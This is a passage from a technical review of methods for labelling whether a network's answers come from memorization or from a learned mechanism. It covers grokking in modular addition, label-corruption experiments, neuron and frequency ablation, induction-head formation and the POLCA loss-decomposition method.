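Testing an anomaly detector requires examples of both kinds, but in a fully grokked network almost no examples depend on memorization. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, removing everything except the key frequencies improved the loss, so no substantial group of pairs can have relied on what was removed. Nearly every pair would get the label "new only", including those the network once memorized.

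One way to get memory-dependent examples is to corrupt some of the training answers. Another is to apply the labels to a checkpoint from the middle of circuit formation, when the network has both mechanisms. The average losses suggest how the labels on the training pairs would change.

| Checkpoint | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Likely label for a training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,400 | low | high | old only |
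| Middle of circuit formation | between | between | mixed |
| Epoch 14,000 | high | low | new only |

In the middle of this phase, some pairs may be overdetermined and others joint. Nobody appears to have published how many pairs fall into each class, or whether individual pairs change over at clearly different times. If they all changed over together, a checkpoint from then would contain only one class, and its labels would be useless for testing a detector. This is easy to check by plotting individual pairs' scores at several checkpoints.

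The held-out pairs shouldn't be used to fill the gap. At such a checkpoint the network still gets most of them wrong, because leftovers from memorization outweigh the growing Fourier signal. The labels describe what produced the network's own answer, so these wrong answers count as products of the old mechanism. A detector could then score well by separating wrong answers from right ones, or pairs the network hasn't seen from pairs it has. Comparing training pairs with one another is safer, because the network answers all of them correctly and has seen them equally often.

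### Splitting the logit between memory and computation

Varma and colleagues offer a way to measure both mechanisms at once and a theory of why one replaces the other. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a mechanism. In their theory, weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces a larger logit for a given size of weights. The generalizing circuit is equally efficient however many training pairs there are. The memorizing circuit has to store each new pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. Above some critical training set size, the generalizing circuit is the more efficient of the two. Grokking is the delay that results when the network also learns this circuit more slowly.

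To measure the circuits, they project the logits of all pairs and all answers onto the waves cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) at all 56 frequencies. They count the projection as the generalizing circuit's share and the remainder as memorization. For each pair, the logit of the correct answer is the sum of the two parts.

In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The generalizing part had overtaken the memorizing part by step 1,500, but held-out loss started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the new mechanism becomes strong long before held-out performance improves. It also suggests looking for overdetermined pairs near the point where the two parts are equally strong.

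The split is of limited use for labelling single pairs. The projected logit depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*, which is zero for the correct answer to every pair. The generalizing part of the correct-answer logit is therefore the same for all 12,769 pairs at any given checkpoint, and only the leftover part can vary between them.

Varma and colleagues expect the measure to overstate the generalizing circuit, because both circuits favour the correct answer on training pairs and the projection therefore includes some of the memorized signal. They attribute the large negative memorization logits they found in some networks to the same effect.

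The idealized memorizing network from earlier, which adds *h* to the right answer on its training pairs and does nothing else, shows how large this error can be. Projecting onto all the waves averages that *h* over every pair. If 30% of the pairs are in the training set, the measured contribution of the generalizing circuit is about 0.3*h* on both training and held-out pairs, although the network has no such circuit. With only five key frequencies the error is under 0.03*h*, so the filter that Nanda and colleagues use is safer for labelling.

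Another possible repair is to estimate the generalizing part from held-out pairs alone, since memorization should not systematically favour the right answer on those pairs once mirror images are removed. The researcher would average the held-out logits that share the same value of *a* + *b* − *c*, then subtract these averages from the logits of each training pair to estimate its memorized part. This proposal follows from the definitions, but it needs testing.

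The last flaw they list is that the size of the correct logit means little unless compared with the other logits. They weren't sure what to use instead when there are many possible answers, but for labelling, the difference between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one is good enough here too.

### Networks that keep both mechanisms

Varma and colleagues' theory also predicts networks in which neither mechanism dominates. With such a network, the labeller would not need to catch it in mid-change. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling held-out accuracy, an outcome they call semi-grokking. One run with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about 55% held-out accuracy for 10 million epochs before it generalized fully.

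A quicker way to find such networks is to start from one that has already learned to add and continue training it on a small subset of the pairs. If the subset is small enough, the network goes back to memorizing and its held-out accuracy collapses, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Subsets of around 800 to 1,000 pairs produced networks with roughly 70% held-out accuracy. Across these runs, the balance between the two parts of the logit changed by six orders of magnitude, shifting steadily with the size of the subset.

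Ungrokking also helps with labelling because the before model is a clean adder and the transition runs in reverse, making memorization the new mechanism. Excluded and restricted loss still apply but swap roles, since removing the key frequencies now leaves only the new mechanism. Accuracy on the training pairs remains uninformative because the model gets them right throughout. On held-out pairs, a switch from right to wrong shows that memorization has begun to interfere.

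This theory relies on weight decay, and grokking sometimes happens without it, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. But their experiments confirmed its predictions about dataset size, which are the ones a labeller would rely on to set the balance.

### Revisions to the account of the mechanism

A network at the end of memorization may already contain much of the new mechanism, although the three phases suggest otherwise. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons that learned addition modulo 97. Their input weights formed near-square waves, whereas the transformer's formed smooth ones. Swaroop took the first checkpoint with 99% training accuracy, found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, and replaced the weights with ideal waves of that frequency. The real networks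 got almost no held-out pairs right at this stage, but the idealized copies got a substantial share right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already largely present in the weights.

This weakens the claim that the before model doesn't contain the mechanism, but it affects the labels less. The real network still answered held-out pairs incorrectly, so whatever structure its weights contained was not yet producing right answers. A before model's output therefore only needs to not yet depend on the mechanism, which a researcher can confirm by removing the key frequencies from that model as well. A much earlier checkpoint wouldn't help, because the network would not yet have memorized its training pairs and would have no old mechanism to compare against.

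*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible view for two-layer networks, showing that frequencies compete within each neuron from the start of training and that the winner depends on the random initial weights. This competition is already under way, in a disturbed form, during memorization. Two generalizing stages follow, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes weight decay as a threshold that a neuron must cross to survive. On these accounts, the averages change direction at the boundaries between phases, and a checkpoint near a boundary shouldn't be trusted without measuring it.

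Other revisions concern the mechanism itself. Researchers had found two circuits for modular addition, and one network could contain both. The "clock" adds angles, as described above, while the "pizza" averages the two points on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate the groups have in common. They also show that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the three to five in Nanda and colleagues' networks.

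If they are right, a labeller can treat clock and pizza as one mechanism, but the filter may still affect them differently. The further apart two points on a circle are, the closer their average lies to the centre, so the strength of a pizza signal can depend on *a* − *b* as well as on *a* + *b*. Varma and colleagues' projection keeps only waves in *a* + *b* − *c*, so it could discard part of a pizza circuit as memorization. Before using the filter on a new network, it is worth checking that the discarded part has no regular pattern in *a* − *b*.

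One advantage of filtering the logits is that it doesn't require knowing which neurons carry out the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the number of these neurons changed with the learning rule, though little with the seed. Labels based on a list of neurons would therefore need a new list for each kind of training. Overlap between the mechanisms would also be a problem for such labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that in networks trained on partly wrong answers, the generalizing circuit was often a subset of the memorizing one. Removing the shared part would then disable both mechanisms, and an example that depended on memory would look as if it depended on the algorithm.

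## Making memorized and computed answers disagree

In a network trained on correct sums, memory and the addition rule give the same answer to a training pair. Researchers can separate the two by putting wrong answers in the training set, a method called label corruption. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this for addition modulo 97. They replaced the answers to a random fraction of the training pairs with random numbers from 0 to 96, then trained networks on the full set.

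For example, 40 + 70 = 110, so the correct answer modulo 97 is 13. Suppose the training set lists 58 instead. A network that outputs 58 has memorized it, because the addition rule doesn't produce that answer. If the network outputs 13, it has almost certainly computed it, because it never saw 13 as the answer to this pair.

Their standard network was simpler than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. It had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squared the sum of its inputs. Each of its 2,000 training steps used the whole training set. The loss was the squared distance between the network's outputs and a target of 1 for the listed answer and 0 for the other 96.

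### Which pairs get a label

There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs. In the setting they examined most closely, Doshi and colleagues trained on about 4,704 pairs (a data fraction of 0.5) and gave 35% of those, about 1,646, a random answer. They drew the random answers from all 97 numbers, so about 17 would be correct by chance. The counts below follow from these fractions.

| Group | Pairs | Answer in the training set | Label |
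|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, answer now wrong | 1,629 | wrong | memory if the output is the listed answer, rule if it is the correct one |
| Corrupted, answer right by chance | 17 | right | none |
| Uncorrupted training pairs | 3,058 | right | none from the output alone |
| Held-out pairs | 4,705 | absent | rule if the output is correct |

An output that matches neither the listed nor the correct answer gets no label. The 17 pairs whose listed answer happens to be correct are easy to find and drop. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) avoided such pairs by excluding the correct answer from the draw.

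The 3,058 uncorrupted training pairs stay as ambiguous as they are in a network trained without corruption. The network gets held-out pairs right, which shows that the rule would probably have been enough for the uncorrupted pairs, but not that the network used it. Its memorization of the corrupted pairs doesn't justify labeling the uncorrupted ones "memory" either, because it had to memorize the corrupted pairs to fit them but could fit the uncorrupted ones by adding.

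A memorized answer can look like a computed one if the network reuses it for the pair's mirror image, giving (*b*, *a*) the answer it memorized for (*a*, *b*). Corruption can test for this too. About half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and 35% of those mirror images have a random answer. If the network reused the memorized answers, it would get about 17% of the held-out pairs wrong. Its held-out accuracy was close to 100%, so it can't have reused them much. This network has separate weights for the first and second number, which lets it store different answers for the two orders. Liu and Lu found that a network forced to use the same weights for both could not memorize all the random answers.

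### Finding the neurons behind each answer

Doshi and colleagues also wanted to know which neurons produced the memorized answers. They expected neurons that carry out the addition rule to have periodic weights, so they used the inverse participation ratio, a quantity from physics, to measure how periodic each neuron's weights were.

Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights, for the first number, the second number and the possible answers. A Fourier transform turns each list into 97 wave components with strengths *s*₁ to *s*₉₇. The ratio for a list is

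IPR = (*s*₁⁴ + … + *s*₉₇⁴) / (*s*₁² + … + *s*₉₇²)²

The ratio is 1 if all the strength is in one component, 0.5 if two components share it equally, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 do. A neuron's score is the average of this ratio over its three lists. In a network with near-perfect accuracy on both training and held-out pairs, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons from this network one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on held-out and uncorrupted training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off at around 65%, the share of uncorrupted pairs. When they started with the highest ratios, held-out accuracy fell and the network kept giving the listed wrong answers to corrupted pairs. This is good evidence that the low-ratio neurons are needed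 for memorized answers and the high-ratio neurons for computed ones.

As the high-ratio neurons were removed, this network's accuracy on the uncorrupted training pairs also fell, and it fell sooner than accuracy on the corrupted pairs, so many of the uncorrupted pairs seem to need the rule. In a second network, trained with moderate weight decay, accuracy on the uncorrupted pairs held up under both kinds of removal, as it would if those pairs were overdetermined. These results are group averages over a gradual removal, so they can't label any one pair. A researcher could label single pairs by recording which removals each one survives, but Doshi and colleagues don't report this.

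The loss can be misleading in this test. In networks with little or no weight decay, the low-ratio neurons also cancel unwanted terms that the periodic neurons produce. These terms have little effect on which answer has the highest logit but a large effect on the loss, so removing low-ratio neurons can raise the loss even on a pair that doesn't depend on memory. The difference between the answer's logit and the highest other logit is a safer measure. Held-out pairs can serve as controls because the network hasn't memorized answers for them.

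### Which networks are useful for labelling

Doshi and colleagues sorted their trained networks into phases by accuracy. They call the phase "inversion" when a network does better on held-out pairs than on the training set, which happens when the network gives correct answers where the training set has wrong ones. Their cut-offs for 35% corruption are as follows.

| Phase | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy | Answers to corrupted pairs |
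|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | mostly the listed ones |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | some listed, some correct |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | almost all correct |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | mostly the listed ones |

At a data fraction of 0.5, weight decays of 0, 5 and 15 produced the first three phases in order. The memorization phase appeared with too little training data or too much corruption. With a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

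Coexistence and partial inversion are the useful phases, because full inversion leaves almost no examples that depend on memory, and the memorization phase leaves few that clearly depend on the rule. Coexistence supplies the most memory-dependent examples, but they are all wrong answers to training pairs, while the clear rule-dependent examples are right answers to held-out pairs. A detector could again separate the two groups by correctness or by whether the pair was in the training set, without detecting the mechanism.

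Partial inversion reduces this problem because both labels occur among the corrupted pairs. The network saw all of these pairs equally often, each with a random answer, and ended up memorizing some and computing others. The memorized answers are still wrong, however, so correctness still predicts the label. Many labels may also be close calls. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for a few corrupted pairs and found two peaks in every phase they plotted, one at the listed answer and one at the correct answer. The listed answer had the higher peak in coexistence and a much lower one in full inversion, but in partial inversion the peaks were about equally high. A small change to the weights could then switch the output, so the gap between the peaks is worth saving with each label.

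The phase names also shouldn't be taken too literally. With only 5% corruption, a network that gives no memorized wrong answers still has 95% training accuracy, so it counts as coexistence. Measuring accuracy separately on the corrupted pairs avoids this mistake.

The right amount of weight decay must be found separately for each design. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, with 10% of the training answers corrupted and a different loss. Without weight decay, their network memorized everything and got no held-out pairs right, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network had reached coexistence. Weight decay of 0.0001 produced coexistence, 0.0005 made the network drop the corrupted answers, and 0.001 stopped it from learning.

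### A checkpoint that contains both mechanisms

Researchers can also get both mechanisms from a single run that ends in full inversion. Doshi and colleagues found that a network trained with weight decay or a similar regularizer first groks and later unlearns the corrupted answers. When it unlearns them, its training accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to the share of uncorrupted pairs, here 65%. The network contains both mechanisms after it groks and before it unlearns the corrupted answers.

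| Checkpoint | Corrupted pair | Uncorrupted training pair | Held-out pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| After memorizing, before grokking | listed answer | correct | usually wrong |
| After grokking, before unlearning | listed answer | correct | correct |
| After unlearning | correct | correct | correct |

The middle checkpoint is the one to label. The first shows that memorized answers came before the rule, and the last shows what the network computes once memorization no longer determines the output. To find the middle checkpoint, a researcher can plot held-out accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted pairs, then choose a point where both are high.

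Memorizing neurons may remain even after unlearning. Weight decay almost eliminated the low-ratio neurons, but batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, left them in place and gave them less weight. A model can therefore retain a mechanism that no longer shows in its answers.

Memorization can also develop after computation. In *Reason to Rote*, small transformers learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. At first the models gave the correct sums even for those examples, and they started switching to the wrong answers from the training data only after about step 5,000. An example can therefore be labeled as memorized when the output switches from the correct sum to the wrong answer given in training.

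To find out what had changed between the two snapshots, the same researchers ran the later model but replaced its neurons' activity, one layer at a time, with activity from a checkpoint at step 1,000. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's recall of wrong answers and had little effect on new sums. The memorized answers therefore came mostly from changes in how those neurons responded to particular examples.

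### Whether memory and the rule use separate neurons

Doshi and colleagues concluded that their networks give memorization and addition "distinct and independent sub-networks". Liu and Lu tested this under harsher conditions and found the two much more mixed. They used addition modulo 113, with 50% of the pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They corrupted up to 80% of the training answers and trained for 200,000 epochs. Their networks had up to 4,097 hidden ReLU neurons, a more common type that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

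They compared two ways of extracting the rule. The first keeps whole neurons, chosen either by their inverse participation ratio or by the largest contribution they could make to an answer. The second keeps every neuron but only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights.

Filtering improved test accuracy much more than choosing whole neurons did. Even with 80% corruption, which leaves only about 1,277 correct training examples, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The part that the filter removed could still reproduce many of the corrupted answers but did poorly on test pairs. Choosing whole neurons and then filtering them didn't bring accuracy up to the same level, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful parts of the rule.

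In both studies, periodic neurons contributed most to computed answers. Liu and Lu found that in wide enough networks, the set of neurons that worked best for the rule didn't overlap with the smallest set that could reproduce the corrupted answers. But a neuron in the "memory" set can still carry a weak wave that helps with addition, and removing the neuron removes that help. Doshi and colleagues found that low-ratio neurons cancel unwanted terms, which is further evidence against full independence. Their claim seems to describe correctly which neurons matter most in their small quadratic networks, but it is too strong as a general rule.

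This disagreement doesn't affect labels read from the output, since they don't depend on where the mechanisms are. It does affect labels from ablation, where filtering frequencies is safer than deleting neurons if the researcher knows the structure of the task. Filtering isn't a perfect split either, because the outputs of the two filtered halves don't add up to the output of the full network. Liu and Lu also tried it on a transformer, keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights:

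| | Uncorrupted training pairs | Corrupted pairs, listed answer | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

More than a third of the corrupted answers survived the filter. It kept 20 of 56 possible frequencies, far more than the five in Nanda and colleagues' main network, so it probably let through some of the memorized signal.

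*Reason to Rote* also found that memorized answers can depend on steps of the computation. A second model learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require first identifying the mentor. For some questions the training set listed a wrong person, and the model could in principle have memorized that name without identifying the mentor. But when the researchers erased the mentor from the model's internal activity, its recall of the wrong names got substantially worse, though less so than its ability to answer new questions. So when a model repeats a wrong answer from its training set, memory was necessary, but it may not have been enough to produce the answer. Some of these examples would be joint, meaning that they relied on both memory and computation, and identifying them requires an ablation.

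Liu and Lu also found a reason not to label examples by when a network first fits them. In the first few epochs, their networks learned corrupted answers faster than correct ones. The same happened with handwritten digits when 5% of the labels were wrong. After one epoch, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones, but after two epochs it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the right ones.

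Liu and Lu suggest that training on the whole set at once gives each example in the smaller, corrupted group a stronger push. For addition, Wang and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that examples sharing both a number and an answer reinforce each other early on. Two correct examples with the same first number can never have the same answer, but a random answer sometimes matches another example's. They calculate that with 10% corruption, a corrupted example has about two such partners on average, while a correct one has about 0.2. On either explanation, the early lead is weak evidence of which mechanism the finished network uses.

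### Whether corrupted pairs are too artificial

Random wrong answers are unusual things to memorize, so a detector that works on corrupted pairs might fail on ordinary memorized text. There is some evidence that the two kinds of memorization are similar inside a network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied an image classifier trained with 10% random labels and OLMo-2 7B, a language model that had memorized passages of its training text that nobody had planted there for it to memorize. They sorted directions in each model's weights by the curvature of the loss along them, averaged over many examples.

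In both models, ordinary inputs used the high-curvature directions more than memorized inputs did. In the image classifier's last layer, correctly labelled images activated the top tenth of directions by curvature more than twice as strongly as images with random labels. In one layer of the language model, ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text, while memorized text activated the bottom half 23.1% more strongly. Removing low-curvature directions from the language model suppressed recitation, but it also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. Corrupted examples are therefore a reasonable stand-in for verbatim recall, but a poor guide to the many cases between recall and reasoning.

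A second problem is that corrupting the training data changes the network being studied. Merullo and colleagues' classifier reached 68.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 77.2% for one trained without random labels. The effect can be much larger in small models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained transformers on correct modular additions and on subtractions with random answers. Although the two tasks shared no inputs, a model had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn to add unseen pairs than when it was trained on addition alone. A network trained on corrupted data may therefore rely on memory and the rule in different proportions from one trained on clean data.

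Using less corruption should reduce this distortion. *Reason to Rote* reports similar results with 2%, 5% and 10% of the answers corrupted. It also uses wrong sums in which every digit differs from the correct one, so that the model can't get part of a memorized answer by adding. Less corruption also means fewer labels, since corrupting 2% of the 4,704 training pairs in Doshi and colleagues' setting would give only about 94 examples.

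The most important difference is harder to remove. In ordinary training, what a model memorizes is often correct, or at least consistent with what it would have predicted anyway, so it resembles the uncorrupted training pairs more than the corrupted ones. *Reason to Rote* defends synthetic tasks partly because shortcuts in real datasets make it hard to tell whether a model has reasoned at all. That is a good reason to develop and check a labelling method on corrupted pairs first, but the share of examples that depend on memory in those experiments can't be carried over to a language model.

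## Labelling tokens from transitions in language-model pretraining

Nobody plans which mechanisms a language model will acquire in pretraining, or when, so a labeller has to find a transition first and then work out which tokens it affected. The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely, whatever A and B are.

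An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which determines which earlier positions it reads from. Induction needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that came next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. In the larger models this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Their loss on the 500th token of a passage went from less than 0.15 below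 their loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. Standard one-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers, never formed induction heads and never improved much in this way.

### Which tokens changed

Olsson and colleagues compared per-token losses at the start and end of the transition, using the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the changes were on tokens that repeat in the passage. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens, the last being "leys". The name appears several times, and the later model predicted "leys" much better by copying from an earlier appearance.

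The later model also gives "Potter" a lower probability than the earlier model did when "Mrs Potter" first appears. "Dursley" followed both previous instances of "Mrs", so the later model predicts the "D" of "Dursley" instead.

The before/after difference *D* gives this token the wrong label if the labeller measures loss against the actual text. The loss on "Potter" rose, so *D* is negative, although the new mechanism clearly shaped the prediction. The loss on the later model's own answer, the token "D", fell, so *D* is positive by that measure. Olsson and colleagues used the actual text because they were studying what the models had learned. A labeller who has only a log of those losses would have to run both checkpoints again to get the probability that each gives to the later model's answer.

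### Adding ablation to the comparison

The comparison alone can't show that induction heads caused the changes. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may first learn to combine layers at this time, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that need more than one head.

They tested this in the small models, which had up to six layers. They took 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, and recorded how the loss on each changed over the transition. They then removed one attention head at a time and recorded how the loss on each token changed. To measure how far removing a head reversed the transition, they multiplied the two lists of changes token by token and summed the products. The first list corresponds to *D* and the second to necessity, *N*, except that both measure loss against the actual text. In small models made only of attention layers, almost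 all of the improvement in using earlier text appeared to come from induction heads.

The total gives one score per head, so it can't label tokens, but the two lists it is computed from could. A token would count as dependent on induction if the transition made the model more confident in its answer and removing the induction heads made it less confident again. Olsson and colleagues did not publish such labels, and several details of their results would affect any attempt to produce them.

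Their main ablation keeps every attention pattern as it was in the intact model, so removing a head changes only the information that passes through it. But the first head in an induction pair contributes by changing which positions the second head attends to. With the patterns fixed, removing the first head should leave induction largely intact, and *N* would be too small. A full ablation avoids this by letting the patterns change.

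Removing heads one at a time can also hide their importance when several do a similar job, so it makes more sense to remove all the induction heads together when labelling. This also takes much less compute. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because testing every head at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute, but labelling a single after model needs only one extra run over the examples.

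A match with the transition also doesn't identify the mechanism. One six-layer model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, but removing it had much the same effect as reversing the transition. Olsson and colleagues could not explain this. A labeller should therefore identify induction heads by the paper's definition, which is based on what heads do on repeated random tokens, before comparing *N* with *D*.

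Some tokens are probably overdetermined. Removing most of the other heads made the models appear to rely more on earlier text. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models can predict some tokens both in the normal way and by induction, so induction takes over when an ablation damages normal prediction. Finding these tokens requires *S* as well as *N*.

Skipping the ablation and marking every token that completes a repeated pair would miss part of what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested how well this simple rule describes an induction head in a two-layer model. He replaced the head's attention with attention to exact matches and to the first token, which recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would cause. Including matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple rule would miss more in larger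 models, since Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also helped with translation and with matching abstract patterns.

Another of their experiments may provide a better control than an earlier checkpoint. They changed a one-layer model so that each head could use information about the previous token directly, which lets a single layer perform induction. This model went through the transition, while a standard one-layer model trained identically did not. Comparing the two at the same point in training would remove, for each token, most of the general improvement included in *D*. Olsson and colleagues didn't make this comparison. The design change may also have had other effects, so the labels would still need to be checked with an ablation.

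### Influence between tokens during a transition

Later work suggests that induction keeps changing long after it first appears. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints from throughout training. They saw signs of induction from about step 128, which grew stronger for about 30,000 steps and then declined. This agrees with earlier work on the same models by Tigges and colleagues. An "after" model from the end of training may therefore depend less on induction than one from the peak. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that the mechanisms behind a score could change after the transition even if the score stayed constant.

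Lee and colleagues sample many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint's weights, record each token's loss on each copy, and compute the covariance of the losses for each pair of tokens. Their influence score is the negative of this covariance. Scoring pairs of individual tokens takes no extra computation, because the model already computes a loss for each token.

Their theory predicts a peak in these scores during a transition. Suppose a share *p* of the altered copies still behave like the old model and the rest like the new one. For tokens *i* and *j*, the transition then adds this amount to the covariance:

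*p*(1 − *p*) × *D*(*i*) × *D*(*j*)

Here *D* is the average fall in the token's loss from the old behaviour to the new. The transition adds the most when *p* is one half. If the losses on two tokens fall by 2 and 1, it adds 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 when *p* is one half, and 0.09 × 2 × 1 = 0.18 when one copy in ten behaves like the old model.

The formula shows that a peak misses the same cases as the before/after difference. In the earlier example where a new mechanism replaced an old one, *D* was only 0.03. Paired with a token whose loss falls by 2, that example would add only 0.015 to the covariance, even though it depends heavily on the new mechanism. The peak is more useful for finding when a transition happens than for deciding which tokens rely on the resulting mechanism.

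To test the prediction, Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and gave it sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Covariance between repeated tokens from different sequences rose suddenly as induction heads formed, peaked and then levelled off. Covariance between two unrepeated tokens, or between a repeated and an unrepeated one, did not change. The repetition was the only structure the model could use, so this is good evidence that the score picks out tokens affected by induction.

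On ordinary text, they sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, word endings and repeated patterns. By the end of training, the 30 tokens most strongly connected to a given token predicted its class better than chance for every class. But the classes come from the text, so this doesn't show that members of a class share a mechanism.

In a further experiment, giving repeated patterns extra weight in training sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when the heads were starting to form than earlier. The result shows which text helps build the mechanism and when, but a mechanism label needs to show which predictions use it. A token can help build the mechanism even if the model doesn't use the mechanism to predict that token, or the reverse.

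Labels from influence scores would also give Keenan and colleagues' detector an unfair advantage, because it relies on nearly the same measurement.

### How POLCA splits up a token's loss

Induction heads form in a transition large enough to appear as a bump in the average loss, but most transitions are probably too small to do so. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for these smaller transitions without deciding beforehand what the model might be learning. Clustering tokens by their loss curves alone can mix mechanisms together, because one token may benefit from several transitions and two unrelated mechanisms may form at the same time. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), therefore splits each token's loss curve according to how the weights were moving.

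1. At regular intervals in training, POLCA finds the direction in the weights along which the loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each token, direction and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, it multiplies the slope of the token's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. A small correction accounts for the curvature.
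3. It adds up these changes from the start of training, which gives each token one curve per direction.
4. It drops directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because these mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, it drops the tokens whose own loss rose.
5. It clusters the remaining curves separately for each direction and leaves outliers unassigned.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −0.5 along one direction and 0.3 along another, and the weights move by 0.2 along the first and 0.3 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.09. POLCA measures the two changes separately, but the ordinary loss curve shows only the total fall of 0.01, so it looks flat although the model learned something useful for this token.

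Kangaslahti and colleagues date a transition by finding the point where a curve bends most sharply, comparing its change over the next 100 steps with its change over the previous 100. They describe this point as the start of a breakthrough. But for a falling loss, their printed formula picks the point where the drop levels off, so anyone using it to choose a model from before the transition needs to reverse the sign.

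### Tests on addition and English text

In the first test, a three-layer transformer with about 9.5 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers over 10,000 training steps. In 127 + 358 = 485, the tens digit is 8 because 7 + 8 carries a 1. Kangaslahti and colleagues knew which output tokens required a carry, so they could use this to check the clusters. They tracked 5,000 output tokens along 50 directions at about 500 checkpoints, one every 20 steps.

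The table shows the cluster with the highest share of carry tokens under each method, and how many clusters had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves clustered | Carry tokens in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes in ordinary loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
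| Loss split along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random digits, about 45% of tens digits and just under 50% of hundreds digits require a carry, so ordinary loss curves barely separate the carries. POLCA's best cluster is almost pure and contains 73.6% of the carry tokens that POLCA clustered along that direction. This percentage excludes outliers and tokens dropped before clustering. On average, POLCA dropped 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens per direction before clustering, so a missing label is not evidence that a token doesn't require a carry.

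The comparison also somewhat favors POLCA. Ordinary loss produces one set of clusters, while POLCA produces one for each direction it keeps, which gives it many more chances to find a pure cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. The result for random directions suggests that most of the gain in purity comes from splitting the loss, whatever the directions. If a random direction can isolate carrying this well, a direction shouldn't count as "the carrying mechanism" just because it isolates carrying. The high-curvature directions do matter for finding late breakthroughs, because random directions reveal few of them.

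The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained for 14,000 steps on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured 12,600 tokens every 200 steps, which gave about 70 checkpoints. They started with 30 directions and dropped 4 along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them formed one cluster and similar phrases in lists formed another, and one group's loss tended to rise when the other's fell.

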